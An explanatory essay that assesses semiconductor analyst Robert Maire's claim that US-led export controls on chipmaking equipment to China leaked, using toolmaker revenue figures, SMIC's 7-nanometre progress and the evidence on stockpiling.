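# Robert Maire's argument that China's chip-equipment purchases show export controls leak

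## The October 2022 controls and what Maire expected of them

Robert Maire is a semiconductor analyst who argued in 2023 and 2024 that US-led export controls on chipmaking machines were leaking. Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The United States announced sweeping controls on China's chip industry on 7 October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own in 2023. Chinese chipmakers still bought more foreign machines than before. Maire took these purchases as evidence that the controls were leaking and that the threat of tighter ones was pushing China to stockpile. In the autumn of 2022, however, he had expected the companies that make the machines to lose much of their largest market.

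Maire's firm, Semiconductor Advisors, is a registered investment adviser, and most of his posts on the industry website SemiWiki end with his view of the stocks. According to a speaker biography from the industry association SEMI (2024), he was among the first Wall Street analysts to cover chip equipment, and over more than 20 years at Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and other firms he helped raise money for Applied Materials, KLA and ASML. He writes for investors, so he usually asks how a rule will affect next year's revenue.

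### The machines

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, mostly with four kinds of machine. Lithography machines project each layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator, and etch machines remove whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection machines find defects and measure whether the lines are the right width. Of the five main toolmakers, the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography so thoroughly that Maire calls it a monopoly. Three American companies lead in the other kinds of machine: Applied Materials in deposition, Lam Research in etch and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied and Lam, and leads in the machines that coat wafers before lithography and develop them afterward.

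Chip generations, or nodes, are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes, though the numbers no longer measure any one part of the chip. For logic chips, which do the computing, nodes of roughly 28 nanometres and above count as mature.

Export controls on chip equipment are hard to write because one machine can serve several nodes. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a lithography machine can print in a single pass is roughly k times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens. The factor k depends on the process and rarely gets below about 0.28. ASML's best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and, with water between lens and wafer, have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres, fine enough for a 28-nanometre chip. But a fab can also print one layer in several passes,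 a technique called multi-patterning, and two passes bring the same machine down to about 20 nanometres. This requires extra deposition and etch steps and spoils more wafers. EUV machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print lines that fine in a single pass, but ASML has never sold one to China.

### What the rules forbade

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had stated the aim three weeks earlier in a speech quoted in the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. He dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

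The rules turned that aim into three thresholds. SemiAnalysis' *China and USA Are Officially At Economic War*, written the day the rules came out, put the threshold for logic equipment at 16 nanometres. TechNode (2022) listed 14 to 16 nanometres for logic, 18 nanometres for memory and 128 layers for storage chips. The memory is DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on, and the storage chips are NAND flash, which keeps data with the power off and gains capacity by stacking layers. Anything at or below those sizes, or with at least that many layers, counted as advanced.

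The US restricted exports by tool, by end use and by buyer. Certain deposition machines needed a licence for any customer in China. The broadest control was an end-use rule, which depends on what the buyer will make. Under it, even an ordinary spare part needed a licence if the exporter knew it was going to a fab making chips past the thresholds. Evertiq's *The impact of US sanctions on the Chinese semiconductor landscape* summarised this as a limit on supplying any "advanced fabs". SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence, since December 2020. Alongside the October rules, the government also added 31 companies to its Unverified List, which is for firms whose trustworthiness as customers US officials cannot confirm.

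The rules also barred "US persons" from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. This had an immediate effect because toolmakers keep engineers inside their customers' fabs. According to S&P Global, Lam pulled its American engineers out of its Chinese operations and KLA stopped servicing lines that made advanced chips. The equipment restrictions took effect on 7 October itself, according to a briefing carried by the American Economic Association, so companies had no time to prepare.

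The controls did not cover most of what Chinese fabs were buying. The end-use rule did not apply to a company making 28-nanometre microcontrollers, because its chips were less advanced than the logic threshold. If neither the company nor the machine it wanted was listed, the sale was as legal as before. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* called the controls a powerful brake at the leading edge but warned that China was building significant capacity at mature nodes, in sensors, power chips and the microcontrollers used in cars and medical devices.

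American law also covered only some of the equipment that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. Chinese customers therefore had six months or more when they knew the new rules were coming and could still order.

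### Gap, diversion, violation

People who call such controls leaky can mean that they allow gaps, diversion or violations. If a Chinese firm that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars buys an etch machine that would work just as well on a 7-nanometre line, the rules allow the sale and nobody has lied, but China now owns a machine that could do forbidden work. This is a gap in the rules. If the firm later moves the machine to a sister company's 7-nanometre line, the lawful sale has turned into a diversion. It is a violation if the toolmaker's sales manager knew about the 7-nanometre line from the start, wrote "28" on the paperwork and shipped without a licence. Governments close gaps by rewriting rules, catch diversion by checking on machines after delivery, and punish violations in court.

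### A market "cut off overnight"

Maire had expected restrictions. In *LRCX* (2022), a post of 4 August, he reported that the US government had told Lam about broader limits on shipments to Chinese fabs operating below 14 nanometres. China was then 31% of Lam's business. He thought supply problems and the chip cycle would pass, but an embargo could last a very long time.

Maire also thought Lam's managers had misspoken. He reasoned that the limit had to be on tools capable of such work, because it would be "stupid" to let some Chinese fabs have them and not others. But the October end-use rule did more or less that, by making a fab's right to buy most machines depend on what the fab made. The rule therefore had the weakness Maire had spotted in August.

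Maire was cautious when he first responded to the rules. "14NM is a very fuzzy line", he wrote in *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem* (2022) on 13 October, because equipment able to make 14-nanometre chips might include decades-old technology. He thought the effect could range from almost nothing to a virtual ban on business with China, and said anyone who claimed to know was lying. He also doubted that the policy was new. More than 20 years earlier, when he worked on SMIC's stock market listing, US rules had kept China two generations behind, and he saw the October document as putting an existing gap back into writing. Sullivan's speech is evidence against this, since he said the policy of keeping a two-generation lead was no longer enough.

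Three days later Maire was much less cautious. In *Chip Train Wreck Worsens* (2022) he described the toolmakers' largest market as "cut off overnight" and expected some of them to lose around 20% of revenue. He thought Chinese fabs would "start to unravel" without spare parts and service, as the memory maker Jinhua had when American suppliers walked out. He also noted in the post that the sanctions seemed to target only the leading edge, but never quite reconciled this with the damage he predicted. He did take it into account for ASML. On 21 October, in *Is ASML Immune from China Impact?*, he judged the company relatively safe, with about 5% of its 2023 business at risk, because most of what it sold in China was not leading edge.

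In his post on Lam of 27 October 2022, Maire repeated two of the company's own forecasts for 2023, that its China sales would fall by $2 billion to $2.5 billion and that the industry's spending on wafer fabrication equipment would fall by more than 20%. Chief executive Tim Archer had given the first on an earnings call on 19 October. Management gave the second, which took the China restrictions into account, on Lam Research's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, offering the estimate early because demand for memory was deteriorating so fast. Analysts at the bank Berenberg, quoted by AJ Bell (2022), said that the figure matched what the market already believed and that memory accounted for a large part of the expected drop, so only part of it concerned China.

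Lam also expected a smaller loss than "cut off" suggests. The company was taking in about $5 billion a quarter, 30% of it from China, which is roughly $6 billion a year from China. It expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of that, or between a third and two-fifths. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* reported that Applied Materials warned of losing up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year, about a tenth of its total revenue, and hoped to reduce the loss to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

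At first the figures moved in the direction forecast. Lam Research told investors that China's share of its revenue fell from 30% to 24% in the last quarter of 2022, and blamed the restrictions. In January it stood by its estimate of the loss, Bloomberg (2023) reported. But when Lam cut its outlook and more than a tenth of its workforce that month, Maire mainly blamed the memory-chip business rather than the restrictions, writing in *Lam chops guidance, outlook, headcount* (2023) that "Memory is the culprit". He also reminded readers there that he had recommended betting against Lam's shares.

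The forecast for the industry was much too low. Lam had put 2022 spending in the low $90 billions, so a fall of more than 20% implied less than about $75 billion for 2023. The research firm TechInsights later counted $95.7 billion, up 1% from 2022, according to Applied Materials' *2023 WFE Market Summary* (2024). Applied's breakdown shows that spending on NAND sank to its lowest in nearly a decade and spending on leading-edge logic fell, much as the pessimists had expected. But they missed the growth in equipment for the chips in cars, power supplies, sensors and connected devices. Most of those chips are made on mature nodes, which the October rules had left open to China.

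### "Anything they are allowed to buy"

On 1 February 2023, Maire still expected the controls to restrict China, and more severely than before. He wrote on SemiWiki that the new coalition with Japan and the Netherlands was "likely a very effective way" to shut China out of advanced chipmaking. He argued that China would need decades to copy the machines because it lacked the necessary lens makers, software and experienced people. If the allies stopped selling immersion DUV machines, he wrote, Chinese fabs could no longer use multi-patterning to get near EUV dimensions and would fall back to about 28 nanometres. He added that equipment sales to China "might not ever recover".

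Six weeks later, in a SemiWiki post of 15 March, Maire welcomed reports that Washington would tighten the rules again, because the existing ones had "loopholes and work arounds". He argued that withholding EUV did not clearly stop China at 14 nanometres, since multi-patterning could get some wafers past that limit, even if many of them failed. He also thought toolmakers had too much say over what counted as a restricted tool. He wondered whether one might relabel a machine, or limit it in software and later sell the customer the code to unlock it, much as Tesla sold cars with software limits on their battery range.

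The only company Maire pointed to was Applied, which planned to reduce its $2.5 billion loss by "working" with customers. "How exactly does that work?" he asked. He gave no example of a relabelled tool, and there were more ordinary explanations. Applied's finance chief had spoken of seeking licences, and a Tom's Hardware headline said Applied had suggested that Chinese chipmakers might adjust their nodes to avoid the sanctions. A fab that makes its process less advanced to stay within the threshold and keep buying is using a gap in the rules, and its supplier hasn't broken them.

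Maire's own remedy was to limit China to tools for 200-millimetre wafers, the older and smaller size. A customs officer can tell a 200-millimetre machine from a 300-millimetre one, so nobody would have had to judge specifications or end uses. ASML never made immersion machines for 200-millimetre wafers, so 90 nanometres would have been a fairly firm limit for Chinese fabs. The cost would have been enormous, since the plan meant giving up most of the mature-node trade that Washington had chosen to leave alone.

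Later that month, *Caught in the Crossfire*, a SemiAnalysis note by Patel and Ahmad (2023), also described "major gaps in the regulations" and brazen attempts by Chinese companies to evade them. Toolmakers were also lawfully regaining some of the business they had given up. In April, on Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), managers reported that a clarification from the US government let the company ship tools it had earlier excluded, and that mature-node demand in China was stronger.

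Applied Materials' results in May 2023 showed that sales of older-generation tools, and sales to China, had almost made up for weak orders from memory makers and foundries. On 22 May Maire wrote that China "seems to be buying anything they are allowed to buy", though seven months earlier he had described the same market as closed. Purchases that the rules allow are at most a gap in the controls, and Maire did not allege diversion or violations. Nor did he yet treat the purchases as a policy failure. In July, after strong results from ASML, he told investors that worries about China had been overblown. In September, after SMIC's 7-nanometre chip turned up in a Huawei phone, he said the sanctions were porous.

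## September 2023: Huawei's 7-nanometre chip and the claim that controls were porous

At the end of August 2023 Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who had made its processor. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found features on the chip that pointed to SMIC as the maker. These features were finer than SMIC's 14-nanometre process could produce but coarser than those of a 5-nanometre chip, and the spacing of the gates and the lowest wires matched 7 nanometres. SMIC had no EUV machines, yet it was now making chips well beyond the logic threshold in the October 2022 rules.

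In *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?*, published on 20 September, Maire (2023) came close to answering yes. He called the common belief that a chipmaker without EUV would get stuck at 14 or 10 nanometres "patently untrue". When the big chipmakers started work on 7 nanometres in about 2013, nobody knew whether EUV would be ready, so TSMC, Intel and Samsung also developed versions that used multi-patterning. Some chipmakers kept using multi-patterning at 7 nanometres even after EUV worked. Maire thought engineers who left TSMC for SMIC had probably taken this knowledge with them. He also doubted that the older method cost much more, since a DUV scanner costs less than a quarter as much as an EUV scanner.

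Maire argued that SMIC must also have had advanced deposition, etch and inspection tools, because multi-patterning needs them. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA were still shipping large numbers of tools to China, which he said was buying "anything not nailed down". He concluded that the sanctions were "likely very porous", then called SMIC's 7-nanometre chip the proof.

### How 128 nanometres become 32

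Maire was right that multi-patterning depends on machines other than the scanner. ASML's best DUV machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre, in one pass. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a later SMIC chip and found transistor fins only 32 nanometres apart. They worked out that SMIC had started by printing lines 128 nanometres apart, which the scanner could easily print in one pass.

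Suppose each printed line is 48 nanometres wide. The fab coats the wafer with a film 16 nanometres thick, then etches straight down until film remains only on the two side walls of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for every printed line, 64 nanometres apart. The fab coats and etches again, using these walls as the starting lines, to produce four walls for every printed line, 32 nanometres apart. The scanner prints the pattern only once, while the deposition and etch machines are each used at least twice.

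The thickness of the film now determines where the lines fall. If the first film is 17 nanometres thick instead of 16, the final spacings repeat as 33, 32, 33 and 30 nanometres. A fab therefore has to control its films to within a few atoms and needs inspection machines to detect when it hasn't. Maire did not know SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that worked, but he thought SMIC could improve it over time with enough inspection tools from KLA and its smaller rivals.

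### The software switch

Maire argued that the exemption for mature nodes let such machines through. Toolmakers had in many cases stopped building older models, he wrote, so a Chinese fab that ordered a machine for 28-nanometre work might get a current one with a software limit. Often, he said, only a "software switch" separated an advanced tool from a less capable one. He had raised this as a possibility in March and was stating it as fact by September, but he still did not name a machine.

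A simpler version of the claim has better support. SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published eight days before Maire's post, argued that most deposition, etch, cleaning and measurement tools for 7 nanometres, and even for 5, could plausibly be used in a 28-nanometre line too. In that case, the machine would arrive with its full capabilities, and the buyer would not have to unlock anything.

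There is less evidence on the software limits themselves. In *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023), who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, predicted that ASML and Nikon would respond to tighter rules by shipping scanners with software that stopped them from making 7-nanometre chips. Fuller did not report that any such machine existed. A US rule of December 2024 clarified how export controls apply to software keys, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Officials evidently thought keys mattered, but the rule isn't evidence that anyone had used one to unlock a restricted tool.

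Some differences between tools are physical, and a software key cannot give a machine a chemical process that its hardware does not support. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the equipment that Washington added to its control list that October, including wet-etch machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon, and machines that deposit cobalt or molybdenum. But the silicon-germanium etchers are for a newer transistor design than the one SMIC was using, so this example does little to weaken Maire's point about 7 nanometres. His case against the exemption holds up without the software switch, provided that 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre fabs buy the same machines.

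Maire also thought lithography was the one area with a clear line, between EUV and the older 193-nanometre light. The distinction that mattered for SMIC was between different DUV machines, and the 2022 rules defined it poorly. They covered scanners with a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer but required exporters to calculate the resolution with a k of 0.35. For an immersion scanner this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the rules did not cover it, although Fuller pointed out that such scanners can resolve 38 nanometres. Maire did not mention this gap in his September post, though it was more concrete than the software switch.

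### Where SMIC's machines came from

Maire showed that SMIC must have had advanced tools, but not when it got them. According to Stratfor's *China* (2022), SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips for a bitcoin-mining machine since at least July 2021, 15 months before the controls. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* described that chip as a possible step towards a true 7-nanometre process. Liang reported in *TechInsights confirms Huawei's SoC made by SMIC N+2 7nm node* that the phone chip used an upgraded version of the same process.

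The most direct evidence on the tools came six months after Maire's post, when Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, reported for Bloomberg that SMIC had used Applied and Lam machines to make the Huawei chip. Some of their unnamed sources said SMIC had obtained the machines before October 2022, in which case the chip is not evidence that the new controls leaked.

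The chip could still be evidence that an older control had leaked. Since 2020, SMIC's Entity List restrictions had barred it from buying equipment for 10 nanometres or below for its advanced Shanghai fab. According to Fuller, SMIC got around such limits by ordering machines in the name of its older fabs, even when only the Shanghai fab could plausibly use them. It also got spare parts through outside vendors, some of which were probably its own subsidiaries, and one of which had its premises beside SMIC's Beijing fab. The US investigation of Applied Materials also concerned shipments to SMIC in 2021 and 2022.

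Fuller mainly blamed licensing and called the Huawei chip a direct result of it. A source close to American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. Washington was much tougher on the NAND maker YMTC, which it had put on the Entity List in December 2022. But Fuller's own account of the timing makes licensing a doubtful explanation for the first Huawei chips. He wrote that Applied's and Lam's sales to China fell in the nearly three quarters after the October rules and surged only in the third quarter of 2023. A fab could hardly have installed a machine in July, got it working and made chips with it for a phone that went on sale in August.

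SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was lying to toolmakers by ordering machines for 28-nanometre chips and then using them for 7-nanometre ones, and that some people at the suppliers might be knowingly ignoring it. It did not identify a specific order or machine. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam's executives said in October that the company followed strict guidelines and that the practice was probably much less common than people feared, though Lam had an obvious interest in saying so.

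Later purchases mattered more for how many chips SMIC could make than for whether it could make them at all. SemiAnalysis had heard that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. It cautiously assumed that each could process 165 layers an hour and that every wafer needed 60 such layers. A scanner running nonstop for 30 days would then handle 1,980 wafers, and 15 of them nearly 30,000. Downtime would reduce that total, but only about 40 of the layers were critical, so older machines could do some of the rest. In September 2023 exporters could still legally sell SMIC the ASML scanners it needed, the 1980 series, so this was again a gap in the rules. The continuing shipments were therefore better evidence for Maire's argument than the phone he called his proof.

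### The price of a simple rule

Maire still wanted the US and its allies to sell China only tools for 200-millimetre wafers, an easily checked limit he had proposed in March. In October 2023, ASML's managers estimated that the latest US restrictions would affect 10% to 15% of the company's shipments to China, since only a handful of fabs there counted as advanced. They said that the great majority of its DUV machines in China were used to make older-node chips for electric vehicles, communications, industrial devices and renewable energy. Maire's limit would also have blocked sales of new tools to the older-node fabs that used 300-millimetre wafers.

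A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so a fab that switched to 200-millimetre wafers would need more than twice as many for the same amount of silicon. It would also have to stop making 28-nanometre chips.

Maire went beyond lithography because he thought China would find it easier to develop one new lithography machine than to copy every kind of tool at once. Fuller's figures suggest that some kinds of tool were much harder to replace than others. At GTA, a Chinese maker of power and analogue chips on old nodes, Lam and Tokyo Electron together won 13.2% of etch purchases in the first ten months of 2022, and Chinese suppliers won the rest. But China had no commercial presence in lithography and had made very little progress in inspection. A ban on etch tools for the oldest nodes would mostly have sent Lam's remaining customers to Chinese rivals. The lithography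 and inspection parts of the ban would have hurt China far more, and Washington could have imposed those without the 200-millimetre rule.

### The forecast of 5 nanometres

"Don't be surprised when SMIC does 5NM", Maire told his readers. He expected this in the "not too distant future", with high costs and lower yields. SemiAnalysis expected a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026 unless controls were tightened, made with a process that could fit more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre. It estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Since lithography made up about 30% of the cost of a 5-nanometre process, the whole process would cost only about 20% more, not counting the cost of extra defective chips.

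SMIC has advanced since then, but more slowly than that. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a new SMIC process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 chip. N+3 was denser than the process used in the Mate 60 Pro but "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner, writing for SemiAnalysis, measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 13% below the figure their firm gave in 2023. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning. They estimated that SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's first 5-nanometre process, but would be harder to develop than N+3.

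For its newest phones, released in October 2026, Huawei shortened the paths that signals travel instead of shrinking the transistors, according to Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026). The top model's chip has two stacked dies, or pieces of silicon. According to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), one commentator concluded from photographs that the logic die used N+3 and the memory die the older N+2. Huawei put the chip's equivalent density at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, but the new figure counts two layers of transistors over the same area. On this evidence, SMIC's best logic process is still short of 5 nanometres. Maire's forecast may yet come true because he gave no date, but the deadline for SemiAnalysis's is only weeks away.

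Estimates of SMIC's yields have varied widely. In 2023 some commentators put the yield of the Mate 60 Pro chip at 10%. SemiAnalysis had heard of about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, about 86% of chips measuring 1.07 square centimetres would have none (e^(−0.14 × 1.07)). The true yield would be lower, because some chips without defects are still too slow or use too much power. Commerce officials said they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make such chips "at scale". In January 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Bloomberg that "the yield is going to kill you".

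Huawei has since sold several more generations of phones with SMIC chips. If SMIC's yield had been 10%, someone would almost certainly have had to pay for an enormous amount of waste. Yields on the newest chip are harder to judge, but the commentator who studied the photographs thought the finished package might still have a low yield because Huawei was using it only in its most expensive models.

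SMIC's methods are spreading, although Fuller had thought that strict export licensing and a lack of servicing could eventually push the company back to 14 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing both N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld wrote in 2026 that the group's contract chipmaker, Huali, was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its Shanghai plant.

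## October 2023 to September 2024: China approaches half of toolmakers' sales

Two months after he called SMIC's phone chip his proof, Maire turned to how much equipment Chinese fabs were buying. In *The Coming China Chipocalypse*, published on 15 November, Maire (2023) wrote that China accounted for 48% of Lam's business in the latest quarter, 46% of ASML's and 43% of KLA's. He expected a similar share at Applied Materials, which had yet to report, and wrote that China was "cornering the market" on chip equipment.

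Lam Research's *Form 8-K* (2023) and Taipei Times (2023) confirm the first two figures. All three were far above earlier levels. Lam Research (2023) had reported 26% for the previous quarter, and KLA's share had ranged from 23% to 31% in the year to March, according to an investor's notes, *March 2023 Quarter Financials and Analyst Call*. The shares then stayed high for about a year. Maire (2024) put Applied's share at 45% in February 2024, and TrendForce (2024) put it at 43% for the next quarter. Maire's April post on SemiWiki (2024) gave 49% for ASML, and a later SemiWiki (2024) post showed KLA's share still at 42% that autumn.

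| Toolmaker | Quarter | China share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam | July–September 2022 | 30% | TechNode |
| Lam | April–June 2023 | 26% | Lam Research |
| Lam | July–September 2023 | 48% | Lam Research |
| Lam | October–December 2023 | 40% | Maire |
| Lam | July–September 2024 | 37% | Lam Research |
| ASML | January–March 2023 | 8% | Taipei Times |
| ASML | April–June 2023 | 24% | Taipei Times |
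| ASML | July–September 2023 | 46% | Taipei Times |
| ASML | October–December 2023 | 39% | SemiWiki |
| ASML | January–March 2024 | 49% | SemiWiki |
| KLA | January–March 2023 | 26% | *March 2023 Quarter Financials and Analyst Call* |
| KLA | July–September 2023 | 43% | Maire |
| KLA | July–September 2024 | 42% | SemiWiki |
| Applied | November 2023–January 2024 | 45% | Maire |
| Applied | February–April 2024 | 43% | TrendForce |

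ASML's percentages are shares of machine sales, excluding servicing, so they are higher than they would be on Lam's basis. In the first quarter of 2024, ASML sold €1.9 billion of equipment to China (Koc 2024, *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames 'transition year' as high-end chip demand slumps*). That was 49% of its machine sales but about 36% of its total revenue of €5.3 billion.

China was already Lam's largest market in the autumn of 2022, and it was KLA's largest in three of the four quarters to March 2023. Maire (2023) called China Applied's largest customer too, in *AMAT- Facing Criminal Charges for China Exports* on 19 November 2023. At ASML, China did not overtake Taiwan until the third quarter of 2023, and Taiwan still led for the full year, with 30% to China's 29% (TechNode, 2024). China led for the full year in 2024, with 36.1% of ASML's total sales according to Voronoi and 41%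 of machine sales according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025).

### "Scared" into buying

In his November post, Maire blamed the controls for this demand. He wrote that Washington had "scared" China into buying much more equipment than it needed or would otherwise have bought. He argued that the sanctions had therefore backfired, because China would end up a bigger and stronger chipmaker.

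Maire expected the new machines to produce a flood of chips. He argued that steelmakers everywhere would panic if China were buying half the world's steel-milling equipment, and that Chinese capacity had already wrecked the market for solar cells and LEDs. He saw chipmaking as close to a zero-sum business, in which a car chip made in China replaces one made in the United States, Japan or Korea.

Maire thought two American companies, Micron and GlobalFoundries, would suffer most. Micron makes memory, which buyers treat as a commodity wherever it is made. GlobalFoundries makes chips to order but has given up on the newest nodes, so SMIC had already passed it technically and could undercut it on price. GlobalFoundries also makes specialised chips and trusted chips for the US military, but Maire thought the specialised chips gave too little protection and the military market was tiny.

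Maire's reasoning about price rests on sunk costs. Suppose a wafer costs $600 in materials, labour and electricity, plus $900 for its share of the machines. A company deciding whether to build a fab needs a price above $1,500. Once it has paid for the machines, it loses less by selling at $700 than by shutting down. Maire expected Chinese fabs to accept such prices because they cared more about market share than quarterly earnings. Micron has also paid for the machines in its existing fabs, so low prices would first hurt plans for new ones, and Maire singled out Micron's plans for Idaho and New York.

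The argument is partly at odds with itself. If Chinese fabs bought more machines than they needed, many of those machines would sit idle for a while. The flood of chips would then come later than the sales figures suggested, or would depend on fabs installing machines without customers for the chips they made.

This claim is separate from Maire's September claim that the controls were porous. A Chinese carmaker's supplier that buys ten permitted etch machines this year because it fears it won't be able to buy them next year has broken no rule and may never make an advanced chip. That fear would be just as strong, probably stronger, if the controls had no leaks. Maire combined the two claims in his post of 19 November, calling the sanctions "clearly both porous and ineffective" after Reuters reported a criminal investigation into whether Applied had sent machines to SMIC through South Korea.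 If proven, that would be a violation, but the shipments began in 2021 and 2022 and don't explain why China bought so much in the autumn of 2023.

Maire also wrote, without giving a source, that China "probably" accounted for more than half of toolmakers' profits, because they charged Chinese customers much higher prices than they charged TSMC, Samsung or Intel. The companies' results allow a rough check. China made up 48% of Lam's sales, so it would have supplied over half of Lam's gross profit if the margin on those sales was more than about 8% higher than the margin elsewhere (52 ÷ 48). At KLA, where China made up 43% of sales, the margin would have had to be about a third higher.

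Lam's gross margin rose from 45.5% to 47.5% in the quarter when China's share of its sales went from 26% to 48%. If the margin in each region stayed the same, it was about 52% in China and 43% elsewhere, and China supplied about 53% of Lam's gross profit that quarter. But Lam was also restructuring to cut costs, which could account for some or all of the rise.

ASML (2023) told investors in October that its margin had beaten expectations mainly because of the mix of DUV machines it had sold, and that selling fewer immersion machines to China could reduce it. That suggests Chinese customers were buying profitable models, which is different from paying more for the same machine. For China to have supplied half of ASML's gross profit in 2023, when it accounted for 29% of machine sales, the margin there would have had to be almost two and a half times the margin elsewhere. Since ASML's overall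 gross margin was 51.3%, that would mean about 88% in China and 36% elsewhere. Maire's claim may have been true of Lam for a quarter, but a gap that large makes it very unlikely to have been true of ASML over the year.

### The same percentages in money

China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 30% to 48% between the September quarters of 2022 and 2023, mostly because Lam sold less to the rest of the world. Lam's total revenue fell 31%, from $5.07 billion to $3.48 billion. Sales to China rose only about 10%, from $1.52 billion to $1.67 billion, while sales to the rest of the world fell by almost half, from $3.55 billion to $1.81 billion. If China had bought the same amount as a year earlier, its share would still have reached 46%.

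Between the June and September quarters of 2023, China's purchases from Lam roughly doubled, from about $830 million. But the June quarter was a low base. Exports of American-made chip equipment to China had fallen by nearly 40% after the October 2022 rules, according to Apricitas Economics' *The Semiconductor Trade War*. Part of the increase probably came from tools freed by the US government's clarification, which Lam had planned to ship in the second half of 2023.

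Lam's later figures make the autumn of 2023 look less exceptional. Bhagat (2026), in *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?*, reported that Lam's China sales reached $2.28 billion in the September quarter of 2025, up 46.5% from a year earlier, which implies about $1.56 billion in the same quarter of 2024. That made 2024 the third year in a row in which Lam's September-quarter sales to China were between $1.5 billion and $1.7 billion. Yet the company had expected the controls to remove a third or more of that business. Since sales held steady, Chinese fabs must have bought considerably more of the equipment they were still allowed to buy, so Maire was right about the direction.

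ASML's sales are much better evidence of a surge. It sold €5.3 billion of machines in the third quarter of 2023, and China accounted for 46% of that, or about €2.4 billion. Counterpoint Research reported that ASML's revenue from shipments to China tripled in 2023.

In his April 2024 post, written when China's share of ASML's sales jumped ten points to 49%, Maire pointed out that China was spending less than at its peak the year before. He explained that its share had risen because sales to the rest of the world had slowed more. ASML's sales to China were €1.9 billion, about a fifth less than the €2.4 billion of the previous autumn. He thought it more interesting that the United States made up only 6% of ASML's sales. In November, he had not adjusted for slower sales elsewhere when he discussed Lam's results, although he should have.

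The dip was temporary. ASML's machine sales to China rose some 40%, from about €6.4 billion in 2023 to about €8.9 billion in 2024, even though China's share fell sharply at the end of 2024. The 2023 figure is China's 29% share multiplied by the annual total in ASML's *Financial performance*.

### Old orders, weak demand or a stockpile

ASML's managers attributed the surge to a backlog of orders. Chief executive Peter Wennink said in October 2023 that Chinese customers had placed most of the orders for that year in 2022. ASML had delivered well under half of what they ordered over the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded what it could build. When chipmakers elsewhere began to delay their deliveries, ASML could send the machines to China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that many of the orders dated from "2022 and before", according to Bits&Chips' *ASML not immune to downcycle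 after all* (2023).

This explains the timing of the 2023 deliveries well, and it rules out the tightened US rules of 17 October 2023 as their cause. It doesn't rule out fear of further controls, since SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020 and its customers and rivals could see where policy was going. It explains 2024 less well. Wennink said he did not expect such a large volume of DUV sales to China the following year, because ASML had been working through a backlog, but the volume grew in 2024.

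There is also some evidence of a rush to beat the Dutch export limits, which took full effect on 1 January 2024. Koc reported that Chinese chipmakers hurried to get advanced lithography machines before then. But ASML estimated that the new rules would have blocked only a small part of the year's shipments to China. Chinese fabs could keep buying the other machines after the deadline, and they did. They had reason to stockpile those machines only if they feared further restrictions.

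*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of toolmakers' finances by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, notes that the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its export controls every year. Chinese buyers therefore had good reason to fear tighter controls, and Allen considers stockpiling the most likely explanation for their purchases. He cites the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, who said in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less while they "digest" what they had. A month later, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Allen infers that many machines had not yet been installed, though he gives no count.

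Ten months earlier, in October 2023, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, had told investors that he saw "a level of sustainability in China" because its chipmakers had long-term objectives, JW Insights reported. The later remarks, which pointed to lower sales, deserve more weight because toolmakers prefer to tell shareholders that a boom will last.

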